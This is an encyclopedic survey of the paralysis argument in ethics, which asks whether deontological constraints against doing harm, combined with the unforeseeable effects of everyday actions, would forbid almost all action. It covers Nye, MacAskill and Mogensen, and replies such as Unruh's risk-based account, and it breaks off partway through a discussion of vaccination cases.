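# The Paralysis Argument: Do Constraints Against Harm Forbid Almost All Action?

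## Constraints on harm and the first version of the argument, 2000 to 2014

The paralysis argument concerns the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. But ordinary actions, such as driving to a shop, alter later events so widely that over time they cause many deaths nobody could have foreseen, and prevent about as many. If the deaths we cause count for more than the deaths we prevent, it seems we should act as little as possible. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen named the argument in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019) and published a revised version in 2021. Howard Nye had already drawn a similar conclusion from chaos theory in *Chaos and Constraints* (2014). All three reject the conclusion as absurd and count it as evidence against the moral views that lead to it.

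### Doing, allowing and benefiting

Those views belong to deontology, or non-consequentialism, which holds that outcomes are not all that matters morally, so some ways of producing good outcomes are wrong. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes alone. The usual illustration is Transplant, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply them all but would die as a result. If nothing else is at stake, consequentialists have to say that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient. Deontologists reply that there is a constraint against doing harm, a moral barrier to harming someone that holds even when harming would prevent somewhat greater harm. Some deontologists think such constraints are absolute, but many do not. Nye thinks constraints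 are more plausible if they have a limit, so that it would be permissible to kill one person painlessly if that were the only way to save the rest of the world's billions from excruciating deaths.

The constraint rests on the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. Philippa Foot, whose papers shaped the modern debate, based the distinction on the sequence of events that ends in the harm. On her account, someone does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to it or failing to halt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot and later Warren Quinn based the moral importance of the distinction on rights, holding that a right against interference is stronger than a right to help.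 Quinn argued that if others may kill me whenever they stand to gain more than I stand to lose, my body belongs to the community, to use as overall interests dictate, rather than to me. He also stressed that the doctrine concerns what it takes to *justify* a harm, so it can be true even if a man who drowns his cousin and a man who watches his cousin drown are equally wicked.

The doctrine does not by itself explain the judgements that people usually cite in its favour. In Foot's case Rescue, you are driving a jeep to the beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only path that will get you there in time is narrow, and someone walking on it cannot get out of your way. Most people think that you may not drive on. Shelly Kagan saw that this verdict cannot be fully explained by saying that killing one is worse than letting five die, because if you drive on, you actively save five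 people as well as kill one. The doctrine compares doing with allowing, so it does not settle how to weigh a harm you do against a benefit you do. To get the verdict, deontologists need a further principle, that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons to give benefits of equal size. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the harm-benefit asymmetry. Most of the trouble that follows comes from this second principle, because the unforeseen effects of an action include rescues as well as deaths.

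### Effects that nobody can foresee

Derek Parfit pointed out that if your parents had conceived a child at a different time, they would almost certainly have had a different child. An identity-affecting action is one that changes which people come to exist, usually by shifting the time of a conception. Such actions are very common. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines someone pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach each point on their routes at a different time, which speeds up or delays countless other travellers by a few seconds. Some of those travellers were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The help is then among the causes of everything this child does, including the child's own effects on later conceptions. Any other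 action that affects local traffic works in the same way.

In 2000 James Lenman used these facts against consequentialism in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". MIT OpenCourseWare's 2009 notes on the paper set out the argument step by step. Identity-affecting actions normally have huge consequences that we cannot know. Many of the most important things we do are identity-affecting, and a very large number of trivial things we do help cause identity-affecting actions. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. If the rightness of an action depends on all of its consequences, we are clueless about which actions are right.

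Greaves argues that an action's remote effects neither fade nor cancel out. The number of changed identities rises from one generation to the next. And if an action has *n* independent effects, each as likely to add a unit of value as to subtract one, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of *n*, so a hundred times as many effects make the total about ten times as large. But before acting, we have no more reason to think that stopping for the old lady will lead to the better distant future than to think that walking past will. Greaves therefore thinks we should give the two possibilities equal credence, in which case the unforeseeable effects make no difference to which action has the higher expected value. Lenman distrusts the principle of indifference that this relies on, and the principle does give contradictory answers if applied to every way of dividing up the possibilities.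 Greaves thinks it is sound in cases as symmetrical as this one.

If she is right, consequentialists can set these effects aside, since equal chances of killing and of saving cancel out. Deontologists who accept the harm-benefit asymmetry cannot do this, because they hold that saving one life does not fully offset causing one death.

### Nye's butterfly argument

Nye starts from a different source of unforeseeable effects: chaotic systems, in which small changes can lead to very different outcomes. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's example was a butterfly in Brazil whose wingbeat sets off a tornado in Texas. In 2003 the philosopher Laura Cannon wondered whether butterflies that understood Lorenz's discovery might sit paralysed on the branch. Nye thinks that on the usual deontological principles they would be right to do so. He credits the basic idea of his argument to Allan Gibbard.

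*A* is any set of actions by which you could keep yourself alive, however quietly. Nye's example is a hermit who tends his garden with minimal effort and then returns to the foetal position. Even he makes millions of movements over a lifetime, and some of them will almost certainly have dramatic effects somewhere. The harms among these effects are BH(*A*) and the benefits are BB(*A*). Since the effects include events on the scale of a tornado, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will live who would otherwise have died. We have no reason to expect more of one than the other, so we should expect BH(*A*) and BB(*A*) to be about equal.

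The next step applies the constraint against harm. Deontologists disagree about which harms it covers. Some include every harm that would not have happened without our actions, some include only harms linked to our actions by a continuous chain of causes, and some make an exception for redirecting an existing danger. Nye's argument is meant to work for all of these views. Suppose that *M* of the deaths in BH(*A*) fall outside the constraint. Saving *M* people is enough to justify those deaths. That leaves *N* deaths that the constraint does cover, and *N* rescues to set against them.

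Counting your own survival, you kill *N* people and save *N* + 1 by staying alive. A constraint strong enough to forbid killing one to save five must forbid this too, because the ratio of saved to killed is at most two to one and approaches one to one as *N* grows. It makes no difference that you are one of those saved. If a surgeon may not cut up one person to supply organs to two others, the surgeon may not do it as one of the two who need them. So the constraint rules out every way of staying alive and requires us to waste away or kill ourselves. If only deliberate movements count, it would require us to lie as still as we can until we starve. If the effects of breathing and taking up space also count, a quick suicide would probably do less harm. Nye does not think that even the most beneficial life possible would save enough people to change the result.

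Nye admits that a theory is not false merely because it could require us to die, since any sensible theory might do so in terrible circumstances. But he finds it absurd that we would have a duty to die because of unpredictable harms when we can expect our lives to prevent as many such harms and to do more good than harm overall. He concludes that there are no constraints of this kind. This result is awkward for deontologists, who often complain that consequentialism demands too much.

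The argument does not depend on the weather. MacAskill and Mogensen dismiss chaos theory as a red herring and get the same mixture of deaths and rescues from changes in who is conceived. Nye's treatment of a whole life as one choice is more doubtful. No single movement of the hermit's is likely to kill anyone in particular, and a deontologist might say that we choose movements one at a time.

### Small risks and near-certain harm

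That reply had precedents in earlier worries that rights might forbid ordinary life, though these concerned small, direct risks. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of hitting a pedestrian. If each of us has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on us, the drive violates it, and so does nearly everything else we do. Sune Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the Paralysis Problem. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a related problem for absolute constraints, which is how to apply them when we are unsure whether an action would break them.

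The natural answer is to set a threshold, so that an action is permissible only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below, say, 0.1 per cent, the figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses as an example. This may work for a single drive to the airport. It does not help with Nye's argument, because the chance that a lifetime of actions will kill someone through butterfly effects is close to one, which is above any threshold a deontologist would propose.

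A case from Jackson and Smith shows a problem with applying the threshold to each movement separately. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone who is innocently unaware of the danger, and you cannot tell which each skier is. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. Then each shot is permissible when judged separately. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 2 × 0.06 − 0.06², or 11.64 per cent, so you may not shoot both. We could avoid this conflict by judging only individual shots, but then you could shoot both skiers with two bullets and not with one, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

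In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately, because a constraint concerns what an individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces too high a risk of wrongful death, so you may shoot both. This is a better reply to Nye than the simple threshold, because a life that will almost certainly kill *somebody* may still expose each person to only a low risk. But Michael Huemer pointed out that the proposal favours exposing a great many people to a risk just below the threshold, even when someone is sure to suffer, over exposing one person to a risk just above it.

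### Narrowing the constraint

Deontologists might instead limit the kinds of harm that their constraints cover. Nobody who drives to a shop intends the deaths that follow generations later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* defines the doctrine as the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. David O'Brien suggested in a reading group that this could answer the paralysis argument, and Richard Yetter Chappell discussed the idea in his blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021). If constraints apply only to harms that we intend or make use of, we can weigh the remote deaths against benefits in the ordinary way, and the remote rescues offset them.

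A constraint on intended harm alone permits you to drive on in Rescue, because the walker's death does nothing to help the five on the beach. Chappell expects most deontologists to want a stronger constraint, and Nye had already argued that the position is weaker than it looks. Read strictly, it does not even forbid Transplant, because the surgeon needs the organs, not the donor's death, and would be glad if the donor survived. Read more loosely, so that the surgeon counts as intending a harmful effect on the donor's body, it forbids Transplant but still permits running people over. In Nye's case Less Harmful Transplant, you can save five people from organ failure either by taking the organs of one healthy person or by driving over four healthy people trapped in the road between you and a supply of drugs. On the looser reading, the constraint rules out the first option and allows the second,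 so three more people die so that you can avoid intending harm, a justification Nye calls "preposterously narcissistic".

A firm believer in double effect could accept the verdict, since five lives are still more than four. But many of the best-known defenders of constraints, including Foot and Frances Kamm, also recognise constraints on some unintended harms. Quinn thought intended harm especially hard to justify, but he too defended a separate constraint on unintended harm, and under such a constraint the butterfly deaths count again.

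Nye tests two other limits in the same way. Under the first, constraints cover only harms close to us in the chain of causes. In Greater Distal Harm, you can reach five drowning people by either of two roads. On one, your car will press down a platform and crush one person. On the other, it will set off a contraption with hundreds of moving parts that eventually crushes four. Under the second limit, constraints cover only harms to victims we can identify. In More Unknown Victims, a dictator will shoot five innocent people unless you either shoot one other person or press a button that picks four people from a database of everyone in the world and sends robots to kill them. In both cases the restricted constraint gives the wrong answer, because it forbids killing the one and permits killing the four. The second case also counts against a risk threshold for each potential victim, since in a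 world of eight billion people nobody faces more than about a one in two billion chance of being killed by the button.

In both these cases, however, you know for certain that four people will die and roughly how, whereas you don't know which action will cause a butterfly death. A deontologist who follows Lenman's advice to disregard unforeseeable effects can reject Nye's two limits and still resist his conclusion.

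Chappell has a less flattering explanation of why remote deaths seem not to matter. He suspects that deontological intuitions mostly track how salient the harm is. We give outsized importance to victims we can see or touch, and unknown people in the far future are about the least salient victims possible, so a constraint protecting them strikes us as silly. But salience hardly seems a good reason to count one person's death for more than another's. If it is all that separates the walker in Rescue from the victims of a distant tornado, the constraint that protects the walker is doubtful too. Chappell gives no experimental evidence for this explanation, and Nye's robot case suggests that it cannot be quite the whole story, because pressing the button still looks like murder even though the victims are strangers whom the person pressing it will never see.

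## The argument as Mogensen and MacAskill state it, 2019 to 2021

Unlike Nye, who weighed whole lives against each other, MacAskill and Mogensen start with one small choice, in a case they call The Dice of Fortuna. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice. You don't know how many sides they have or who made them. If you shake the box and the total comes out below the average for those dice, the magic will save someone's life. Otherwise, it will kill someone. Either way you get $1. MacAskill and Mogensen think that on standard deontological views you ought to leave the box alone, since neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing. They then argue that driving to the supermarket is much the same kind of bet.

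As stated, the case would lead a consequentialist to refuse as well, because a total equal to the average kills. With two ordinary dice the average is seven, so 21 of the 36 possible rolls kill and only 15 save. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, Wiblin and Harris (2020) introduce their interview with MacAskill using a version in which the two outcomes are equally likely. An even number saves a life, an odd number kills, and each shake earns $10. A consequentialist can then take the money, but a deontologist who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry still cannot.

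### How much a drive to the shops changes

To make the comparison with driving, MacAskill and Mogensen estimate how much disturbance it takes to change who comes to exist. They say that if people have one child each on average, an action that affects 700,000 days of people's lives has probably altered a conception. This figure looks far too high. A seventy-year life lasts about 25,600 days, so one child per life means one conception per 25,600 person-days, and 700,000 person-days is about 27 lifetimes. In the interview, MacAskill put the length of a life at 70,000 days, or about 190 years. Wiblin and Harris assume a life of 30,000 days and two children, and get 7,500 days.

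The corrected figure strengthens the argument. Suppose a drive across a city slightly changes the day of 10,000 people. The chance that the drive alters a conception rises from about 1.4 per cent, at one conception per 700,000 person-days, to about 32 per cent, at the corrected rate of one per 25,600. MacAskill and Mogensen also point out that a small change to someone's day will slightly change the days after it. An action that slightly alters the rest of even one person's life will on average alter the timing of one conception.

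Mogensen and MacAskill use figures for road accidents to show how an action can lead to deaths. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so each driver has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being in a fatal accident. Once an action has replaced 10,000 future drivers with different ones, about 100 of the new drivers will be in a fatal crash, and about 100 of the drivers they replaced would have been. They expect the numbers of deaths caused and prevented to keep growing, into the hundreds or thousands and perhaps the millions.

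They prefer this argument to Nye's because small causes can have large effects in systems that are not chaotic, and because chaotic systems are often stable on a large scale even when unpredictable in detail. The point about stability is correct but does little to weaken Nye's argument. A region may get the same number of tornadoes every decade regardless of butterflies' wingbeats, but a wingbeat may still affect which town a tornado hits, and the constraint against harm protects individuals.

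### From unforeseeable harm to paralysis

Call driving to the supermarket *D* and sitting motionless at home *A*. In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Almost anything you do has vast unforeseeable effects, some of them harmful and some beneficial.
2. You have no more reason to expect a given harm to follow *D* than to follow *A*.
3. If the harm follows *D*, you have done it. If it follows *A*, you have only allowed it.
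4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
5. Reasons to do good are not stronger, by anything like the same margin, than reasons to allow good to happen.
6. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones.
7. So you should choose *A*, and in general do as little as possible.

The doctrine of doing and allowing concerns objective reasons, which depend on what in fact happens. Someone deciding whether to drive does not know what will happen, and so needs subjective reasons, which depend on the evidence. MacAskill and Mogensen derive subjective reasons from objective ones using a method from a 2018 paper by the philosopher Seth Lazar. You first rank the possible outcomes by choice-worthiness, meaning how strongly your objective moral reasons favour them. The description of an outcome includes how it came about, so an outcome in which you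 break a promise or use someone as a mere means can rank below one with worse results. You also need a scale for how much better one outcome is than another. For each option, you then multiply the choice-worthiness of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, and you choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose that killing someone counts six times as much as saving someone, which is slightly more than is needed to forbid killing one person to save five. A fair shake of the box then has an expected choice-worthiness of ½ × 1 − ½ × 6, or −2.5 lives, and a dollar is too little to outweigh that loss.

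Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central tenets of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off, though this approach may look like consequentialism. The deontologist still decides how to rank the outcomes. A more serious difficulty is that MacAskill and Mogensen leave out the sacrifice required of the agent. As Unruh (2020) explains in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Lazar's own standard of permissibility balances expected choice-worthiness against that sacrifice, and a lifetime of sitting still requires the agent to give up nearly everything.

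Wiblin raised a similar worry in the interview, asking whether shaking the box would seem more acceptable if the prize were a normal human life. MacAskill allowed that morality might never require anyone to die, in which case you could buy food when you would otherwise starve. But he said that most outings, such as a drive to the cinema, are nothing like that. His reply is fair for a single outing but less convincing for all of them together, because someone who gives them all up has given up most of what people live for.

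According to MacAskill and Mogensen, choosing a more worthwhile errand would not avoid the problem. Saving a child's life sets off a lifetime of further effects, so actions with large foreseeable benefits tend to have even larger unforeseeable effects. These have a long time to build up, since the Earth should stay habitable for complex life for about another billion years. Moving into a bomb shelter in Utah, where you could stay active without affecting anyone else, would not help either, because buying the shelter, stocking it and travelling there would already involve the kind of action ruled out by the argument.

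MacAskill and Mogensen note a precedent in Jainism, whose most devout followers take great care to avoid harming any living thing. The ideal death in Jain ethics is *sallekhana*, which involves sitting motionless until one starves. MacAskill and Mogensen treat their argument's conclusion as a reason to give up either the doctrine of doing and allowing or the harm-benefit asymmetry, unless deontologists are willing to escape it by devoting their lives to the long-run future. MacAskill recalled, however, that when one journal's editors voted on the paper, one of the eight accepted the conclusion and asked why it counted as a reductio. The 2021 version, published in *Philosophers' Imprint*, makes the same case with small changes of wording. Its abstract adds that constraints on harm entail, "absurdly", that we should do as little as possible.

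### Why doing good must not outrank allowing it

A formula that is not in the paper helps to show which of these comparisons matter. Suppose you expect *N* deaths and *N* rescues among the unforeseeable effects whichever option you choose, and *D* also brings a foreseeable gain *g*. Let h_D be the weight of a harm you do and h_A the weight of a harm you allow, and let b_D and b_A be the weights of a benefit you do and a benefit you allow. If *V* is expected choice-worthiness, then

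V(D) − V(A) = g + N[(b_D − b_A) − (h_D − h_A)]

If a harm you do has a weight of 6, as before, and everything else has a weight of 1, the part in square brackets comes to −5. If *N* is 100, driving is then better than sitting still only if the foreseeable gain is worth more than saving 500 lives. Even if killing is only 1 per cent worse than letting die, so that h_D is 1.01, the groceries would still have to be worth more than saving one life.

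*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that MacAskill and Mogensen never defend a premise they rely on, that the harm-benefit asymmetry is strong enough to forbid everyday actions given the actual ratio of benefits to harms. If the benefits vastly outnumber the harms, everyday actions might be permissible. But if you should expect ten rescues for every death after driving to the shops, you should also expect ten for every death after staying at home. As long as a benefit you do counts no more than a benefit you allow, the rescues add the same amount to both options, and the only difference is in how the deaths count.

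Deontologists could avoid paralysis if reasons to do good outweighed reasons to allow good by exactly as much as reasons against doing harm outweigh reasons against allowing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen call this view the Inverse Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. If it were true, the bracketed term would be zero, the unforeseeable effects would cancel out, and any gain, however small, would be enough to justify going shopping.

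Their counterexample to the inverse doctrine is a case called Medicine. You can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people whom you cannot reach. They think you should clearly let the other person save the five. In Rescue, Foot's case of the jeep on the narrow path, your reason against killing one person is stronger than your reason against letting five die. The inverse doctrine therefore implies that your reason to save one person yourself is stronger than your reason to let someone else save five. With the weights above, b_D would have to be 6, and the first reason would outweigh the second by six to five, which seems plainly wrong.

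Medicine is an imperfect test. If the other person was about to use the vial, then giving it to your own patient takes a rescue away from five people, and some deontologists would call that doing harm. Southan's *Summary*, a guide to the paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, describes a case with one life on each side: you can give the last vial to Zoe, or let Ava use it to save Bree. Southan thinks you have no strong reason to save Zoe yourself, which suggests more directly that b_D and b_A are about equal, but admits that deontologists have no official position on this.

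A weaker inverse doctrine would avoid the objection from Medicine but would not prevent paralysis. If a benefit you do counts twice as much as one you allow, you should still let the other person save the five, but the bracketed expression only rises from −5 to −4. The harm-benefit asymmetry also makes the full inverse doctrine hard to hold. If allowed harms and allowed benefits have equal weight, the bracketed expression reduces to b_D − h_D, which the asymmetry implies is negative. To keep both principles, a deontologist would have to say that allowed harms outweigh allowed benefits by as much as harms we do outweigh benefits we do. We would then have to mind one unforeseen death far more than we welcome one unforeseen rescue, even as bystanders.

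### Is sitting still a way of allowing harm?

MacAskill and Mogensen admit that staying still does not always count as allowing harm. In Earthquake, a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a tremor throws you on top of a woman, who will suffocate if you stay there. You may not stay there even if keeping still would save five other people, although it is ordinarily permissible to let one person die to save five.

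Bennett's general account of the distinction causes more trouble. It depends on the weakest fact about your behaviour that would complete an explanation of the outcome. On his account, you made the outcome happen if that fact rules out most of the ways you could have moved, and otherwise you allowed it. In the interview, MacAskill illustrated the idea by comparing drowning with strangling. A bystander who ignores a drowning person could dance or make a rude gesture instead and the person would still drown, but a strangler could save the victim by doing almost anything else.

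If you sit motionless from now on, a future will follow that almost no other behaviour would have produced, so on Bennett's account you make that future happen. The same is true if you go out, so unforeseeable harms would then give you no reason to prefer staying in.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that you can make a whole future happen without making any single event in it happen. Suppose sitting still leads to three events, while every alternative leads to exactly two of them, and each event is missing from a third of the alternatives. You merely allow each event, because it would also have happened under most of the alternatives, but you make the combination happen, because all three occur together only if you sit still.

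The logic is sound, but it is doubtful that the real future is like this. The example works for a death next week that would have happened whether you sat still, danced or read a book. But if almost any behaviour eventually changes who comes to exist, hardly any alternative to sitting still would lead to the same car crash three centuries from now. On Bennett's account, you would then make that crash happen by sitting still. MacAskill and Mogensen claim only that the matter is unclear, and admit the idea is "pretty hard to get your head around".

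MacAskill and Mogensen's better argument is that Bennett is wrong about stillness. In a case called Explosion, Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room while electrically charged dust settles. Unless he moves, the dust will close a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's account Henry kills Bill. Most people would say that he lets Bill die. Bennett answered that this judgement depends on Henry making no effort. If Henry strained to keep still because he wanted Bill dead, it would sound less natural to say that he merely allowed the death. This answer is awkward for MacAskill and Mogensen, because anyone who followed the paralysis argument would have to make a great effort to keep still.

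To deal with this, MacAskill and Mogensen turn to a variant by Quinn in which Henry is also holding a net. If he keeps it exactly where it is, it will catch five people falling from a great height. Quinn thinks that Henry may stay still, however hard he has to strain. Since it is normally wrong to kill one person to save five, they conclude that Henry's stillness either is not doing harm or has the moral character of allowing harm.

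Mogensen and MacAskill are unsure what makes Earthquake different, so they are not fully confident that their argument requires immobility. One likely difference is that your own weight stops the woman breathing. On Foot's account you are keeping the harmful sequence going, whereas someone who sits at home neither starts nor sustains the sequence that ends in a distant crash. If the argument does not require immobility, Mogensen and MacAskill suspect that some other way of life will minimise the harm we do, such as acting on every impulse and never making a plan. They think this would be only slightly less unpleasant than immobility, and that a requirement to live this way would work just as well as a reductio.

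Unruh grants that sitting still is a way of allowing harm, partly because deontologists would gain little by denying it. If sitting still is also a way of doing harm, then every option involves doing harm, and it seems plausible that we should choose the one that does least. Unruh expects that in practice this would lead to the very demanding duties of beneficence that most deontologists reject. MacAskill made the related point in the interview that if sitting still is also a way of doing harm, then everything we do is seriously wrong, unless the least wrong option is always permissible.

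A deontologist who gives these replies, denying that stillness is allowing, escapes paralysis but may still have to spend a lifetime preventing disasters. If stillness is also doing, then h_D and b_D apply to both options, the part in square brackets is zero, and you may drive to the shops to get groceries. The demanding duties return only if some other option, such as working to prevent a pandemic, can be expected to reduce the number of future harms.

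### People who would not otherwise exist

The remaining objection concerns the size of *N*. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an action harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it, so you can harm only people who would have existed anyway. But the argument relies on actions that change who exists, so a drive to the shops should be able to harm fewer and fewer people as the generations pass. This is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem, and it might shift the balance back towards the effects we can foresee.

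MacAskill and Mogensen reply that deontologists tend to be sceptical of the counterfactual account, and their impression is that it appeals mostly to consequentialists. The account also makes it hard to explain why you should not sell weapons to a murderous dictator who would otherwise buy the same weapons elsewhere, since the victims would be no better off if you refused. But this reply will not persuade a deontologist who accepts the account.

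Their other, more general answer is that the victims who matter for the argument are the people run over by drivers whose existence depends on the drive. At first, most of these victims would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an action owed their existence to it. In the interview, MacAskill suggested about a hundred years, and Wiblin and Harris say one or two hundred.

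Even on the shorter estimate, an action could still harm many people. Wiblin and Harris estimated that one drive causes hundreds of early deaths, while MacAskill spoke of hundreds of thousands. With the weights used above, a hundred deaths are enough to forbid any errand worth less than 500 lives. But a limit of a century or two weakens the claim that unforeseeable effects always outweigh foreseeable ones, because the billion years after that no longer count. If *N* stops growing, a large enough foreseeable benefit can outweigh it. A deontologist who accepts the counterfactual account could then permit a mass vaccination campaign that saves enough lives, but not a trip to buy milk.

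## Replies about responsibility and risk, 2019 to 2023

Nobody can predict the distant deaths that follow from a drive to the shops, other people's decisions come in between, and the chain of causes is too long to trace. A deontologist might use any of these facts to deny that the driver does the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen answer each with a short case. Unruh agrees that none of the three is enough, but thinks it is enough that the drive does not make any particular person more likely to come to harm.

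### Knowing that someone will die, but not who

Lenman advised disregarding any effect that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. He thought this especially natural for non-consequentialists, who care more about living virtuously and with mutual respect than about the "quite futile project" of improving the distant future. But it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. If only effects that we can know will happen counted, we could ignore every mere risk, however reckless it was to take.

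If an effect counts as foreseeable when its probability is above some threshold, that threshold has to fall as the harm gets worse. In MacAskill and Mogensen's case Button, pressing a button will bring you a modest benefit, and the chance that it will kill one person is just below the threshold. Before pressing it, you learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. Clearly you should reconsider. Lowering the threshold for worse harms means weighing how likely a harm is against how bad it is, and the paralysis argument already involves that weighing.

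Unruh thinks Lenman's reply also relies on an ambiguity about what we can foresee. We cannot foresee whom our actions will harm, or when or how, but we can foresee that they will harm someone. If you tip an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue, your ignorance of the details does not make your action permissible.

Unruh does think that some harms are too remote to count as things we do. In one example, a dog smells your shopping, runs across the road and distracts a pedestrian, who drops a cereal bar. A child with a severe peanut allergy finds and eats it. She thinks you have not harmed the child, because the harm was neither direct nor reasonably foreseeable. But if it is enough to know that some harm or other will follow, hardly any harm is too remote, since a lifetime of shopping is bound to lead to a few such accidents. The well example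 is convincing for a different reason, because the chemical leaves the people who drink from the well less safe than before.

### Other people's choices and long causal chains

Quinn suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing should not cover harms that are remote from what we do and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case they call Arms Trader, in which a dictator wants to buy weapons that you know his regime will use to murder civilians. If you refuse to sell, he will buy them from a competitor. They think the doctrine explains why you should refuse anyway, because by selling you would take an active part in the killings. They agree with Foot that having someone killed is morally much the same as killing them. It may sound wrong to say that Charles Manson killed the people whose murders he ordered, but they attribute this to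 how we use the word "kill".

A comment on *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* calls this case "close to a strawman". The commenter distinguishes between being one of the countless causes of an event and making that kind of event more likely. When we say that carbon emissions caused floods in Lisbon, we mean that they made such floods more likely, not just that the rain would have fallen differently without them, which is true of almost any earlier event. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit Arms Trader, where the sale doesn't make the killings more likely either. A simpler difference is that the trader knows what the buyer will do with the weapons. In any case, Quinn's restriction would not remove all the deaths, because many of them result from car accidents in which nobody does anything wrong.

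The third reply comes from Fiona Woollard's 2015 account of doing harm. She holds that you do harm only if an unbroken sequence of suitable facts links your behaviour to the harm. Facts about what happened are usually suitable, but facts about what did not happen are suitable only in special cases, such as the fact that a heart has stopped beating. A causal chain that runs for centuries has so many links that at least one is probably unsuitable. If each link independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being suitable, the chance that all 10,000 links in a chain are suitable is about one in 22,000.

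In Mystery Box, an illusionist called Fantastico shows you an opaque box containing a machine with millions of parts. He doesn't know how it works, only that if you press the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you press it, you obviously kill that person, although you have no idea whether every link between the button and the death passes Woollard's test. MacAskill and Mogensen do not say whether the mistake lies in the test or in the way the reply combines the probabilities. In the comments on *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, a reader proposed a gentler version, in which a harm counts for less the more indirectly we cause it. The answer was that this would discount the death in Mystery Box far too much.

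Pressing the button in Mystery Box endangers someone who was safe, as happens in the well case. It is much less clear that driving to the shops endangers anyone who was safe.

### Why permission to take small risks is not enough

Unruh first considers whether we have a general permission to put others at some risk. Woollard defends the doctrine of doing and allowing much as Quinn did, by appealing to each person's authority over their own body. Unruh points out that a ban on all risk would take that authority away, since we could not drive, use a gas oven or cook for friends. The reasoning behind the doctrine therefore supports a permission to take some risks. This permission does not cover dropping stones from a balcony onto the pavement for fun, because giving up that hobby is a very small sacrifice.

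Missing one trip to the supermarket is also a small loss, but Unruh thinks we should ask how much we would lose by giving up every action that carries the same type of risk, which here means nearly everything we do. Like a simple risk threshold, the permission fails because it covers only small risks, and a drive is almost certain to lead to a death eventually. Even if the permission covered some of the remote harm, she thinks we might still have to do much less than we do now.

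### Harm that raises nobody's risk

Unruh's own solution depends on whether we judge an action ex ante, by the risks at the time of choice, or ex post, by what in fact happens. Suppose that if Cora drives to the supermarket today, Dave will die early in 200 years, and if she stays at home, Eugen will. Looking back, we can say that Cora's drive killed Dave. But when she is deciding, the drive is as likely to prevent any given person's early death as to cause it.

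Three cases with a rock show why this might matter.

- In Doing, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is very likely to fall soon.
- In Allowing, the rock is already there and Ann leaves it.
- In Replacing, Ann swaps the rock for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment.

If the new rock hits a car, Ann has done harm in Replacing just as she would have in Doing, but in Replacing the drivers were already in as much danger before she acted. She also cannot simply take the first rock away. Unruh thinks Ann should give up more to avoid putting a rock on an empty rail than to avoid swapping one rock for another. Similarly, a cyclist in the morning rush who slightly alters everyone's position on a road with broken glass may change whose tyre bursts without raising anyone's chance of a burst tyre.

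She argues that everyday actions are like Replacing. In 2021 a commenter in the forum thread *Mogensen and MacAskill the paralysis argument* similarly suggested that constraints might cover only foreseeable effects on each person, but thought this could "get tricky with possible future people". For instance, Dave may exist only if Cora drives, in which case her drive seems to raise his risk of an early death from zero. But Cora has no more reason to think that a given possible person will exist only if she drives than that they will exist only if she stays at home, so the symmetry seems to hold for possible people as well.

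In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), a later version of the view, Unruh explores the claim that if an action raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this claim, h_D equals h_A in the formula for comparing a drive with sitting still, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out and the drive is permissible.

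In places the thesis claims only that the reason against doing harm is "much weaker" in these cases. That would not be enough to avoid paralysis, since even a 1 per cent difference between the two reasons can rule out a trip for groceries. They have to be equal or very nearly so.

### Must we care about having done harm?

Someone might object that Cora knows she will turn out to have killed somebody, and that this should bother her whatever the risks were beforehand. Unruh answers with two vaccination cases. In Vaccination A, an officer facing an outbreak orders a mass vaccination, knowing that some vials are contaminated and will cause the disease but that there is no time to test them. The order seems permissible, although it will certainly make some people ill who would otherwise have stayed healthy. Unlike a trip to the supermarket, however, the vaccination improves everyone's prospects.

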